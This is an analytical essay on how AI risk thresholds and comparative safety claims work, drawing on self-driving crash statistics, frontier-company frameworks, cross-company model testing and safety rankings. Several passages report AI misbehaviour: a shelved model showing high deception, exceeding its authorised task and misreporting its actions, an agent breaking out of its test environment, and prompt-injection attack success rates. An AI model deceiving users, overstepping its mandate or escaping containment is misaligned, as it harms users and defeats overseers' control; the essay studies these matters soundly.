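All twelve companies scored below 25% on defining their tolerance for risk. Their thresholds often used words such as "severe" and "acceptable" without measurable conditions. The reviewers point out that a company that states no limit still has one, implied by its choice of safeguards, but outsiders cannot examine it or notice when it becomes weaker. Many frameworks also left companies free not to act, using phrases such as "may consider" even for decisions as important as pausing development.

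Overall scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. A company that matched the best performer on each criterion would have scored 54%. Immature science therefore explains only part of the low scores, since other companies had already made many of the missing commitments.

The review scored only what companies wrote, and a company may be more or less careful than its documents suggest. It gave companies credit for having commitments without judging how good those commitments were. One reviewer, Siméon Campos, was also the lead author of the proposal that supplied the benchmark, so a company with a different idea of good risk management might dispute the criteria. That dispute would matter less for the missing tolerances, because the companies themselves use the word "acceptable" and could be expected to explain it.

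In April 2026, Ziosi and colleagues described this gap as part of a wider problem. In established risk management, an organisation decides at the planning stage what level of risk is acceptable, before it measures anything, and later compares its measurements with that level. Most AI standards predate general-purpose models, and many of the newer safety practices fit this sequence badly or may even undermine it. Most organisations also fail to list systematically how people might misuse their systems, so any estimate of total risk would start from an incomplete list.

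The survey separates three kinds of problems: those that need more science, those where practice conflicts with established risk management, and those where organisations have not done what experts agree on. Acceptable risk involves all three. Nobody knows how to reliably measure the yearly risk of a frontier model, but a company doesn't need a scientific breakthrough to write down the most risk it would accept.

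### What the EU Code of Practice requires

The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, is voluntary, but developers that sign it can use it to show that they comply with the AI Act. It covers "systemic" risks such as large cyberattacks, biological weapons and loss of control. For each one, developers must define measurable tiers of risk, usually based on a model's capabilities, and explain how they will use the tiers to decide whether the risk is acceptable. They must allow a safety margin, and may proceed only if they find the risk acceptable.

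The Code does not say how much risk is acceptable. It also tells developers to estimate and model risks with "state of the art" methods but does not define them. Experts have not agreed on what these methods are, according to *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026). Under its own framework, for example, OpenAI estimates the probability and severity of harm for several risks, and records why it considers a model's risks acceptable and what could make that reasoning out of date. As a safety margin, it has treated some models as over a threshold when it could not rule this out. But the framework's section on accepting risk contains no numbers, and the final decision is a "holistic judgment".

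The Code also makes an exception for models that are "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model. If a model qualifies with respect to a particular risk, the developer may skip the evaluation by independent outside experts that the Code would otherwise require, but must still decide whether the risk is acceptable.

The reference model must meet three conditions. It must ordinarily have already gone through the full process and been found to have acceptable risks. The developer must know enough about its design, capabilities and safeguards, so in practice it is likely to be one of the developer's own models or one whose weights the developer can inspect. And there must be no other good reason to think its risks are unacceptable.

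The new model must not score more than negligibly higher than the reference model on suitable benchmarks of dangerous capability. The developer must also foresee no materially different way for the new model to cause harm, and know of no difference in design or safeguards that would make it riskier than the reference model.

Like the European railway rules, this rule accepts a comparison only with a system already found to be within the threshold. A developer usually cannot use a rival's secret model as the baseline, because it does not know enough about that model, and being safer than a reckless competitor would not satisfy the rule. The weak point is how the reference model was found acceptable. Railways can rely on years of accident records, but for an AI model the evidence that B ≤ T is its developer's judgement against tiers the developer defined.

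### Proposals for explicit limits

In *Risk Thresholds for Frontier AI* (2024), Leonie Koessler, Jonas Schuett and Markus Anderljung suggested the more direct approach of setting a limit on risk itself. For example, a risk threshold might forbid a system from raising the chance of criminals causing a given amount of damage by more than a given number of percentage points. They considered risk thresholds more principled than capability thresholds but harder to check. They therefore advised companies to choose a risk threshold first, use it to set capability thresholds, and rely mainly on the capability thresholds to make decisions. American nuclear regulators use their safety goals in much the same way. Koessler and colleagues also thought that governments had the best claim to set the limits.

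Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, has suggested that the risk of AI causing human extinction should be no more than about 1 in 100 million a year. With about 8 billion people alive, that is equivalent to an average of 80 deaths a year worldwide. Each person's risk would be a hundredth of what British regulators treat as broadly acceptable. The stricter limit seems reasonable, since extinction would kill everyone at once and leave nobody to learn from the mistake.

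The physicist Max Tegmark has urged AI companies to calculate the chance of losing control of a highly advanced system, as Arthur Compton did for the chance of disaster before the first nuclear test in 1945. Compton later said the physicists went ahead after estimating the chance of igniting the atmosphere at slightly under 3 in a million. Taking that risk once is equivalent to about 300 years of risk at Russell's limit of 1 in 100 million per year. A limit therefore has to specify the probability, the period it covers and the number of times developers may take the risk.

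### Whether anyone can estimate the probabilities

Jackson and colleagues argue in their paper on cyber threats that thresholds should be quantitative, because a number lets people see how close a system is to the limit. A number would also allow comparison with other dangerous activities and make any later weakening of the threshold visible. Estimating the risk of accidents that have hardly ever happened has a precedent in the 1975 American Reactor Safety Study, which broke a nuclear disaster down into a chain of smaller failures, estimated the probability of each, and combined them.

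That method assumes that engineers can list most of the ways a system could fail. Jackson and colleagues, who drew on a workshop with 22 experts, consider this a poor fit for frontier AI. The models work on almost any task, in settings nobody planned for, and their plausible output can hide errors. Attackers' methods also change. Where data are missing, analysts have to ask experts, and getting well-calibrated probabilities from them is difficult.

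The errors also multiply. Analysts might know the probability of each step in a five-step attack only to within a factor of three in either direction. If all five errors point the same way, the estimate for the whole attack could be wrong by a factor of 3⁵, or 243. With an estimate of 1 in a million, the true probability could be anywhere from about 1 in 4,000 to 1 in 243 million. A developer that wants to launch a product could easily choose assumptions that put the estimate below the limit.

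This is a strong argument against licensing a model on the grounds that its calculated risk falls just under a very small limit, but a much weaker argument against having the limit. Suppose the best estimate of a catastrophe is 1 in 100 a year, with the same uncertainty. Even the lowest risk in that range, about 1 in 24,000, is thousands of times above Russell's limit. Rough estimates can therefore show that a system fails a strict standard long before anyone can show that a system passes it. Whether a developer could ever gather enough evidence to pass is a separate problem.

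Some researchers sort risks into broad bands instead of estimating exact probabilities. The framework of Wisakanto and colleagues, which Jackson and colleagues describe, traces how a system's features could lead to harm, puts each risk in a band and records the assumptions behind that choice. This is less precise than a nuclear risk calculation, but readers can at least see which assumptions they dispute.

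### Red lines

A red line forbids something outright instead of setting a tolerable level of risk. The idea comes partly from treaties banning chemical weapons, biological weapons and anti-personnel landmines. In March 2024, Chinese and Western scientists meeting in Beijing proposed several red lines for AI, including one against systems that copy or improve themselves without explicit human approval.

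A rule that forbids an outcome outright avoids bargaining over how much danger a benefit is worth. It also removes the temptation to adjust a risk estimate until it falls within a limit. But nobody can prove that the chance of a forbidden event is exactly zero, so regulators must still decide how much evidence is enough. They must also choose a line they can enforce in time. Inspectors could not act on a ban on causing human extinction until it was too late, but they could test whether a model can copy itself to outside computers. A red line of that kind is a capability threshold that developers may not cross, whatever safeguards they have.

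### When OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra

On September 28, 2026, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, a model that fell short of the company's own standard. It had planned to release the model in October, and people expected it to appear in ChatGPT and the coding tool Codex, according to CNA's *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (2026). Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model had shown high levels of deception and was willing to go beyond what users had asked without checking with them, as Ray (2026) reports in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'*.

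The decision is good evidence that a self-imposed standard can constrain a company, because OpenAI gave up a planned launch. If it had only wanted to be safer than its least safe competitor, it might have gone ahead. However, Kanchwala's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'* (2026) again reports comparative details. The model did worse than its predecessor on two evaluations, one testing whether it stayed within its authorised task and the other whether it reported its actions accurately.

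A new model can do worse than an older one without exceeding a fixed limit. To judge whether it exceeded the limit, outsiders would need to know what the limit was and how far each model was from it. The same company set the limit, ran the tests and interpreted the results. If it had released the model, it would not have broken any numerical limit set by a regulator.

### OpenAI's proposal for shared thresholds

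OpenAI had already called for shared standards on when AI development should slow down or stop. It gave more detail on November 30, 2026, in *People must remain in control of the future*, by its chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman. They propose limits on how capable superintelligence may become relative to people. These limits could loosen as safety methods improve and human abilities grow. A developer would have to show that it had sufficient safeguards before passing each threshold.

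The argument for shared limits is that a careful company otherwise loses ground to its competitors. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that OpenAI stopped training and testing its strongest models for a time in September, "at a real competitive cost", after an AI agent broke out of its test environment. A common threshold would impose such pauses on every developer.

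To measure progress towards a threshold, OpenAI suggests perplexity, a score of how well a model predicts text. The model reads a passage and gives a probability to each next token, which is a word or part of a word. If N is the number of tokens and pᵢ is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next, then:

perplexity = exp(−(1/N) × Σ ln pᵢ)

Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text, and a lower score is better. A model that gives every correct token a probability of 1 in 10 has a perplexity of 10, and raising that probability to 1 in 5 lowers the perplexity to 5. The measure is continuous, and evaluators can use it to compare models from different companies if they use the same text and adjust for differences in how the models divide it into tokens. But perplexity is even less directly related to harm than a test of hacking ability is, because two models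 could predict text equally well while one obeys its instructions and the other deceives its users.

OpenAI partly addresses this by suggesting that the first threshold should depend on whether people can still monitor what models do. It does not say where that threshold should be, who would check that companies comply, or what would happen to those that don't. In a commentary on *People must remain in control of the future*, the education researcher Stephen Downes (2026) dismissed the proposal as a fancy way of saying there are no limits.

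A capability limit that moves as safeguards improve can be reasonable. If better safeguards halve the risk from a model of a given ability, developers could build somewhat more capable models without increasing the overall risk, R. This works only if the safeguards reduce risk at least as much as the looser limit adds to it. To check that, an inspector would need estimates of R before and after the change, and a value for the maximum acceptable risk, T, to compare them with.

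## Showing that one system is safer than another

A relative claim, R = k × B, needs no acceptable-risk threshold, but it does need a reliable value of k. A developer can make k look better by choosing a dangerous baseline, by counting only the worst failures of its own system, or by comparing easy conditions with hard ones. A sound comparison has to meet five conditions:

- It names the baseline.
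- It counts the same outcome in the same way for both systems.
- It matches exposure, so that both systems face similar conditions and the rates share a unit, such as crashes per mile.
- It covers enough events for a confidence interval (the range of values the data leave plausible) that excludes "no difference".
- It publishes data that others can check.

Automated driving comes closest to meeting all five, because police record human drivers' crashes and the US road safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), requires operators of driverless cars to report theirs.

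### Waymo's comparison with human drivers

Waymo runs driverless taxis in several US cities. Its latest figures cover 271.3 million driverless miles up to June 2026 in Phoenix, Los Angeles, Austin, Atlanta and the San Francisco Bay Area. Compared with average human drivers over the same distance, its cars had 82% fewer crashes that injured anyone and 95% fewer that caused serious injury or death. The company counts crashes regardless of fault and includes injuries to people outside its cars. The table shows the injury crashes by type.

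| Type of crash | Expected from human drivers | Waymo | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Between vehicles at an intersection | 404 | 15 | 96% fewer |
| One vehicle hits another from behind | 169 | 88 | 48% fewer |
| With a pedestrian | 93 | 7 | 93% fewer |
| Single vehicle | 72 | 2 | 97% fewer |
| Between vehicles side by side | 68 | 12 | 82% fewer |
| With a cyclist | 65 | 9 | 86% fewer |
| Secondary crash, after an earlier collision | 55 | 23 | 59% fewer |
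| With a motorcycle | 43 | 8 | 82% fewer |
| Other | 20 | 3 | 85% fewer |

For intersections, the ratio of the two crash rates is:

k = (15 ÷ 271.3) / (404 ÷ 271.3) = 15 / 404 ≈ 0.037

Waymo has already scaled the figure for human drivers to its own mileage, so mileage cancels out of the comparison. The weakest result is for rear-end crashes, perhaps because careful driving can do little to stop other drivers from running into the car.

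To find the margin of error, Waymo treats crashes as independent random events. On that assumption, a fleet that had 15 crashes could plausibly have a long-run average of 8 to 25 over the same distance. If the human figure is exact, the true reduction at intersections is therefore between 94% and 98%. Serious crashes are much rarer. Waymo's published rates imply that its cars had three, compared with about 58 for human drivers, which puts the reduction between 85% and 99%, also far from zero.

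Results for single cities can be much less certain. Waymo reports a 100% reduction in serious crashes in Atlanta, but human drivers would have had only about two in the 8.6 million miles its cars drove there. A fleet no safer than human drivers would have no serious crashes over that distance about 15% of the time.

### How Waymo built the human baseline

Waymo's researchers used police crash records and official mileage estimates for the counties where the company operates. They kept only passenger vehicles, left out freeways, and gave more weight to the neighbourhoods where Waymo drives most, because some streets are more dangerous than others.

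The comparison with human drivers depends heavily on location. Human drivers have 6.71 injury crashes per million miles in the parts of San Francisco where Waymo drives, but only 1.95 in Phoenix. Waymo's rate in San Francisco is 0.67, which is 90% below the human rate there but only 66% below the human rate in Phoenix.

Waymo also raised the human injury rate to account for the 32% of injury crashes that NHTSA estimates are never reported to police. Without this adjustment, the overall reduction would be about 74% instead of 82%. The true adjustment may differ from city to city. Waymo made no such correction for serious crashes, which probably biases that comparison slightly against its cars.

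A subtler mistake is to compare a company's count of crashed vehicles with a national count of crashes. In 2022, drivers in the United States travelled 3.2 trillion miles and had about 5.9 million police-reported crashes, which involved 10.5 million vehicles. That is 1.9 crashes per million miles, but 3.3 crashed vehicles per million miles. A company reports how often its own vehicles crash, so the second rate is the right comparison. Using the first would make a fleet that crashes as often as human drivers look almost twice as dangerous.

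Waymo could not adjust for everything. Crashes are more common late at night, for example, but the official mileage figures are yearly averages that do not show what time of day people drive.

The method has had outside scrutiny. Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues (2025) applied it to 56.7 million miles in a peer-reviewed paper, *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks*, and Waymo now applies it to each new batch of data. Anyone can download the mileage, crash list and human baseline. Waymo's release notes (2025) link to older versions and explain changes in method.

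Two other kinds of evidence agree with the main result. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) compares the mix of crash types across all companies that report to NHTSA. It needs no mileage data, so it cannot show how often cars crash, but its findings are consistent with Waymo's results. The insurer Swiss Re, working with Waymo, counted insurance claims over 25.3 million miles. According to *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026), injury claims were 92% lower than for all human drivers and 90% lower than for people driving the newest vehicles, so Waymo's use of modern cars explains little of its advantage.

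### What Tesla compares

Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, steers and brakes, but a human driver must watch the road and take over when necessary. Its crash figures therefore measure the safety of the software and the driver together, and are weak evidence of how safe the software would be alone. In November 2025 Tesla claimed that FSD had seven times fewer major collisions than the US average. Philip Koopman, an expert on automated-vehicle safety, argues in *New Tesla FSD safety data* that this claim does not stand up to scrutiny.

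One problem is that a comparison may count different outcomes for each system. A June 2026 letter to NHTSA, published by Senator Markey's office (2026), points out that Tesla counted its own crashes when an airbag deployed, but counted other people's crashes when a vehicle had to be towed away. Towing is also common after milder crashes. If tow-away crashes were twice as common as airbag crashes, a Tesla no safer than any other car would look twice as safe. The letter adds that federal data on airbag crashes were available.

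The baseline is also weak, because, as Koopman notes, the average car in the US figures is more than 12 years old. Tesla's own data show how much this could matter. According to Drive Tesla Canada's *Tesla Releases New FSD Safety Stats After Crossing 8.2 Billion Miles Driven* (2026), the US average is one major collision every 660,000 miles, while manually driven Teslas with active safety features, such as automatic braking, have one about every 2.2 million miles. These Teslas already go more than three times as far between major collisions as the average car, which leaves roughly a further factor of two for FSD itself.

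Tesla calls the comparison with manually driven Teslas the most direct and statistically valid one, because both groups use the same cars and recording equipment. This avoids the problems of vehicle age and crash definitions, but the comparison still doesn't control for driving conditions, because drivers choose when to switch FSD on and may take over when the road gets difficult.

The mix of roads can by itself make one system look safer than another. Suppose FSD and human drivers both crash once per million miles on highways and three times per million miles on other roads. If FSD does 36% of its miles off the highway and human drivers do 70%, FSD will average 1.72 crashes per million miles and human drivers 2.4. FSD will look 28% safer even though both are equally safe on each type of road. Tesla publishes a separate comparison for driving off the highway, where it claims five times fewer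 collisions, but that category still includes both quiet suburbs and crowded city centres.

The same effect can also make FSD look worse. *Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans* (Motorhead, 2026) reports that the share of FSD miles driven off the highway rose from 36% to 42% in about a year, and that FSD's miles per collision fell. In the example above, that shift in road type would raise the crash rate by 7% without any change in how well the software drives.

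Tesla gave similar evidence to Swedish and Dutch regulators, including safety figures that researchers consider misleading, as Stan (2026) reports in *Tesla gave European regulators misleading self-driving safety data*. Tesla's *Article 39*, a summary of its European studies, reports 793,000 miles of test driving without a collision "due to" FSD's performance. Unlike Waymo's count, this one leaves out crashes that Tesla attributes to other causes. The distance is also short. At the US average rate, a driver would have about 1.2 major collisions over that distance, and none about 30% of the time.

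Critics can make these mistakes too. Tesla also runs a small robotaxi service in Austin, which had 14 crashes in an estimated 800,000 miles. Fortune (2026) found that the robotaxis crashed about four or eight times as often as human drivers, depending on which of two baselines it used. The higher figure assumes that an average American crashes once every 500,000 miles, which is close to the national rate for crashes. The right comparison is the rate for crashed vehicles, which is about one per 300,000 miles. With that correction, the robotaxis crashed about five times as often. Even this may overstate the difference, because robotaxi companies must report minor bumps that human drivers never report to the police.

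### What a sound comparison leaves open

Waymo's comparison meets the five conditions well, and the evidence that its cars injure fewer people per mile is strong. But Waymo says the comparison is not meant to establish whether the cars are reasonably safe, and that it decides this before each release through a separate safety case.

One reason for caution is that Waymo does not yet compare fatal crashes separately. Its cars have not driven far enough for a statistically significant result, and showing that a very rare failure is rare enough takes an enormous number of miles. The "serious injury or worse" category includes deaths, but three crashes are too few to show much about how often the cars kill people. Waymo also reconstructed fatal human crashes in Chandler, Arizona, and simulated how its software would have driven in them. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver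 who started it, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. These results are encouraging, but simulations of old human crashes cannot include mistakes that only a computer would make.

An average can also hide a bad software release. Waymo pools all its miles, old and new. If a faulty version ran for eight weeks at two million miles a week, it would account for about 6% of the total. Even if that version tripled the injury crash rate, the overall reduction would fall only from 82% to about 80%.

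Lower risk per mile does not guarantee fewer crashes in total either. Waymo argues that its service could increase crashes only if it raised total mileage by more than 80%. But the break-even point depends on what people would have done without the service. Waymo could drive more than five miles for each human-driven mile it replaced before injury crashes increased, while almost every ride that replaces a train trip adds some risk.

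### The school-bus recall

In the United States, drivers must generally stop for a school bus that has its red lights flashing and its stop arm out. In September 2025, Waymo began widely using a software release that changed how its cars predict what other road users will do. Some cars stopped for a bus as required, but the software then calculated that they were blocking the bus and drove them past it. Waymo reported this in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). When it filed the report, Waymo knew of 12 citations and no collisions.

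The crash comparison could not have revealed this fault, because nobody had crashed. It was also a new kind of failure, because a single update gave the same fault to more than 3,000 cars, while human drivers who pass school buses make the mistake individually. When NHTSA opened an investigation after the first widely seen incident, it reasoned that a fleet driving two million miles a week had probably done the same thing before.

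Waymo's safety board considered how often human drivers illegally pass school buses and decided to recall the software anyway. When the company announced the recall, it pointed out that its cars had twelve times fewer injury crashes with pedestrians than human drivers, according to Bloomberg Government's *Waymo Plans Software Recall to Address Bus Incidents* (2025). But a good overall record with pedestrians does not excuse a driver from stopping for children at a bus, because that duty applies at every stop.

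The fix did not end the problem. According to a letter in NHTSA's files, the Austin school district counted 19 violations, including five after Waymo wrote on November 5, 2025 to reassure the district about the software updates. In one violation, a student was still in the road. Waymo was updating cars until November 17, so some of the five may have involved the old software.

A later case had a different cause. On January 12, 2026, a Waymo car in Austin was the first vehicle to stop for a school bus, according to NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary report from the US accident investigation board. The car sent a remote worker in Michigan a question asking whether this was a school bus with active signals. The worker answered "No", and the car drove on while the stop arms were still out. Five other vehicles also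 passed the bus, so Waymo's car broke the law even though it behaved no worse than most of the traffic around it.

In November 2026, NHTSA began to examine whether the recall had worked, because most of the incidents it had identified came after the fix (Claims Journal, *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations*, 2026). Waymo replied that it had received no citations since March (Bot Mutiny, *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix*, 2026). The investigation is still open.

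### The careful and competent driver

Waymo's baseline includes every driver on the road, including those who are drunk, tired or looking at their phones. This is the right baseline for estimating how the service changes current crash rates, but it is a low standard for deciding whether a machine drives well.

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 sets a higher standard. It requires the government to publish safety principles designed to ensure that approved vehicles are at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers". The phrase echoes British criminal law, which defines careless driving as driving below the standard of a competent and careful driver. The principles must also aim to make British roads safer than they would be without these vehicles.

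The Act adds absolute requirements. To count as self-driving, a vehicle must be able to travel to an acceptably safe standard and with an acceptably low risk of breaking traffic law. A car that regularly ignored stop signals would therefore not qualify, even if it crashed less often than careful human drivers.

The higher baseline is harder to measure. Suppose impaired and distracted drivers cover 10% of all miles and cause half of all injury crashes. The remaining drivers would then have 44% fewer injury crashes per mile than average, and Waymo's advantage over them would be about 68% instead of 82%. Nobody knows the real figures, because official statistics do not record how many miles people drive drunk or distracted. Waymo has used simulations to compare its software with a model driver who is sober and always watching the hazard, but it cannot calculate a crash rate for such drivers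 on real roads. A regulator applying the British standard will have to combine crash data with simulations, driving tests and judgement.

### Comparing systems when nobody knows the right answer

AI models have no equivalent of police crash records. Many harms go unreported, others appear years later, and the worst ones have not happened. In *MARIA*, the framework for replacing existing processes with AI, Chen and colleagues argue that comparison is often the only practical way to measure safety in such situations. Even an organisation that has only assumed its old process was safe can run the old and new systems on the same cases and compare the results.

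The framework suggests three kinds of comparison that don't require evaluators to know the correct answers. The first is predictability, or whether a system gives consistent results when the same case comes up again. The second is capability, or how well it does the parts of the job that evaluators can measure. The third is interaction dominance, or which system prevails when they work against or alongside each other.

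*A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) applies the idea to judging bids for contracts. It compares a pair of human evaluators with a pair made up of one human and one AI system on 200 invented cases. The pair with the AI system was inconsistent 0.2 percentage points less often, and the paper concludes that it is no worse than the human pair.

The evidence for that conclusion is weak. If each arrangement were inconsistent in 10% of cases, two independent samples of 200 would leave a margin of error of about six percentage points on the difference between them, so the new arrangement could be noticeably worse. Consistency is also an imperfect substitute for correctness, because two evaluators who share a prejudice can agree and both be wrong. Chen and colleagues are right that a comparison can be useful when the truth is unavailable, but it won't reveal mistakes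 that the old and new processes share.

### When OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other

In August 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic published the results of a joint exercise in which each ran its own safety tests on the other's models. OpenAI tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, and Anthropic tested GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini. Each company relaxed some of the external safeguards on its models so that the tests could run.

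Neither company's models did better on every test. Anthropic found that GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were more likely than Claude models to help with simulated misuse, but that o3 did as well as Claude or better in most areas. OpenAI found that Claude models followed a developer's instructions well when a user tried to override them, but resisted jailbreaks less well than o3 and o4-mini.

How much safer one model looks than another depends on the outcome measured. In OpenAI's test of factual accuracy, the Claude models declined to answer up to 70% of the questions and made few false statements, while OpenAI's reasoning models answered far more often and made more mistakes. Suppose one model answers 30 of 100 questions and gets 10 wrong, while another answers 90 and gets 40 wrong. The first makes a quarter as many errors per question asked, but three-quarters as many per question answered. A user who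 mainly fears false information could reasonably choose the first model, and one who needs an answer could choose the second.

The exercise met the first two conditions fairly well, because the baselines were named models given the same tests. It did not match real exposure, because the companies designed many scenarios to provoke bad behaviour, and customers use the models with all their safeguards on. A failure rate of 10% in the tests therefore does not mean that one in ten conversations goes wrong. Outsiders could not easily repeat the tests, which the companies had built for internal use.

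OpenAI also warned that it was not attempting an exact like-for-like comparison, because it had different access to the two sets of models and knew its own much better. Familiarity can distort the results in either direction, since a company may have trained its models to avoid the failures its tests detect, but may also know better how to make them fail. Still, having a rival run the tests removes one important source of bias, because a company cannot then publish only the tests on which it knows its own model does well.

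### The AI Safety Index

The Future of Life Institute's index compares companies rather than models. For the July 2026 edition, seven experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators in six areas, using evidence collected up to June 3. The institute says the experts graded against "absolute performance standards", so a company's grade does not improve merely because its rivals do worse, although its rank can. Meta rose from sixth place to fourth while its grade improved only from D to D+.

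The table shows the Future of Life Institute's overall grades beside its grades for existential safety, which covers how companies are preparing to prevent advanced AI from causing human extinction or escaping control.

| Company | Overall grade | Score (out of 4.3) | Existential safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | 2.66 | D+ |
| OpenAI | C | 2.28 | D+ |
| Google DeepMind | C | 2.01 | D |
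| Meta | D+ | 1.32 | F |
| Z.ai | D- | 0.88 | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | 0.87 | F |
| xAI | F | 0.65 | F |
| DeepSeek | F | 0.47 | F |
| Mistral | F | 0.33 | F |

Anthropic has the highest overall grade but ties with OpenAI for the highest grade in existential safety, a D+. (The accompanying text lists the highest grade in this area as a C-.) The overall grade is an average, so good marks for sharing information can offset poor preparation against catastrophe. If existential safety counted for half, Anthropic's overall grade would fall to about a C and OpenAI's to about a C-. No weighting of the six areas is neutral, and someone worried mainly about extinction has good reason to ignore the overall grade.

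Companies have objected that the index misses much of their work. Google DeepMind said its approach to safety went well beyond what the reviewers captured in the July 2025 edition. The objection has some merit because the grades rely largely on what companies disclose. Axios reports in *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) that the four lowest-ranked companies, Alibaba, xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral, did not answer the institute's survey. They may be less careful than the others or just less open. The index cannot fully distinguish between the two, although a company that wants credit for its safety work can publish it.

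The AI Safety Index names the companies it compares and grades them on the same indicators. It does not match exposure, because it does not measure harm. eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* points out that the scores do not certify how safely any model performs in use.

Readers can examine the evidence behind the grades, but the institute keeps each reviewer's grades confidential and gives no margin of error. Small differences in score may therefore mean little. OpenAI is 0.27 points ahead of Google DeepMind, and one of the seven reviewers could have closed that gap by grading OpenAI two letters lower.

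## How public statements turn "safer" into "safe"

AI companies seldom say outright that a model is safe. They more often say that it is the most secure they have built, or that it beats its rivals on a test, and readers who want to know whether the model is dangerous take the comparison as an answer. The comparison can be accurate and still mislead, because the company doesn't say how much risk remains and readers assume that the risk is acceptable.

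### Leaving out the comparison

When Google launched Gemini 3 on November 18, 2025, the company called it "our most secure model yet". Only the words "our" and "yet" show that Google was comparing Gemini 3 with its own earlier models. Google said the new model flattered users less and was better at resisting prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a web page or document that the model reads. A salesperson who shortens this to "Gemini 3 is secure" turns a relative claim into an absolute one.

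A developer can keep making this kind of claim for years. If its first model carries a 10% risk of catastrophe and each new release cuts the risk by a fifth, it can truthfully call each of the next five releases its safest model ever, even though the fifth still carries a risk of about 3.3%.

A writer can make clear that a claim is relative in only a few words. In *Claude Mythos*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz wrote of an Anthropic model that "by the standards of LLMs, Mythos looks highly aligned". LLMs (large language models) are the technology behind chatbots, and an aligned model behaves as its developers intend. Because Mowshowitz included the comparison, readers can still ask how good those standards are.

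Readers can also mistake first place for a pass mark. On November 24, 2025, Anthropic announced that Claude Opus 4.5 was harder to trick with prompt injection than any other frontier model. Its chart supported the claim. In tests by the security firm Gray Swan, a single attack on Opus 4.5 succeeded about 5% of the time, compared with 12% to 13% for the leading models from OpenAI and Google. But attackers who could try ten times got through about a third of the time, and a real criminal can try more often than that. In June 2026, Anthropic reported that its newer Mythos 5 had the best result yet on a Gray Swan benchmark. A business deciding whether to let such a model read its email needs the success rate itself, and needs to know what a hijacked model could do with the access. (Rankings of companies have the same limitation: the top grade in the latest AI Safety Index was a C+.)

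### Failure rates and substitute measures

In *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (October 27, 2025), OpenAI announced that an update had reduced unsatisfactory responses by 65–80% in conversations involving psychosis, suicide or emotional dependence on the chatbot. On a set of difficult conversations about suicide and self-harm, the new model met the company's standards 91% of the time, up from 77%.

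These percentages alone do not show how many people got a bad answer. Unusually, OpenAI also reported that about 0.15% of its weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. ChatGPT had more than 800 million weekly users at the time, so that is about 1.2 million people a week. If 1% of them received a poor response, that would be 12,000 people a week. The real number is unknown because the 9% failure rate comes from conversations OpenAI chose for their difficulty and doesn't apply to ordinary ones. The percentages also don't measure severity, since a clumsy phrase and a response that helps someone plan a suicide both count as one unsatisfactory response.

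Companies also let readers assume that a model's test results describe how it behaves in actual use. When Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June 2026, it announced that misaligned behaviour in its automated assessment was "low, and similar to that of Opus 4.8". In such an assessment, software puts a model through simulated situations and scores what it does.

The June score may have been accurate for simulations, but Anthropic already knew that its models could behave differently in real use. Two months earlier, in its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, it had acknowledged that its automated tests struggled to imitate long sessions on networked computers, where the worst behaviour occurred. By September, Anthropic had raised its estimate of catastrophic alignment risk from "very low" to "low", citing greater uncertainty after incidents in which its models had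 misbehaved during cybersecurity evaluations.

### Effort offered as a result

Google also said that Gemini 3 had been through the "most comprehensive set of safety evaluations" of any of its models. More testing makes a company more likely to find problems, but the amount of testing does not show how many problems it found or how many it fixed before release.

Effort and results can be hard to tell apart. In the foreword to Anthropic's *2026 Public Benefit Report* (2026), co-founder Daniela Amodei promises "concrete proof of our progress" and writes that nobody should have to take it on faith. One of her examples is that defenders used Claude to find more than 33,000 serious security flaws in widely used software. That is a real result, since attackers might have exploited each flaw. But the remaining risk depends on how many of the flaws were fixed and how many others attackers can find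 with similar models. Progress is also a relative measure, because it is measured from a starting point and doesn't show how much is left to do.

### "Some of the strongest safeguards in the industry"

In September 2026, Jacob Coxon, who had done research at both Anthropic and OpenAI, resigned from Anthropic and accused the two companies of "gambling with our lives". Associated Press' *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026) reports that his posts reached more than 100 million people overnight, and that Anthropic has long presented itself as more responsible than the other leading AI companies.

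Anthropic replied that it had "some of the strongest safeguards in the industry". A spokesperson pointed to the company's tests for dangerous abilities in cybersecurity and biology, and to its frontier safety framework, the responsible scaling policy. City AM reported the reply under the headline *Anthropic touts 'strongest safeguards' as AI warning dogs IPO push*, which drops the qualifiers "some of" and "in the industry".

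Coxon had said that neither company was acting responsibly. That accusation was absolute, so Anthropic could not rebut it by showing that it was more careful than OpenAI. Anthropic's reply compared the company with an industry in which several companies had just received an F from the AI Safety Index. The words "some of" weakened the comparison further, since the second- or third-best company could say the same. Anthropic cited a testing programme and a policy as support, but these were mostly evidence of effort.

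Anthropic did not claim that its safeguards were sufficient. The spokesperson acknowledged that AI would bring "unprecedented risks" and said the industry should adopt a lawful, verifiable way to pace the release of powerful models. The reply misleads readers mainly when they take it as an answer to Coxon.

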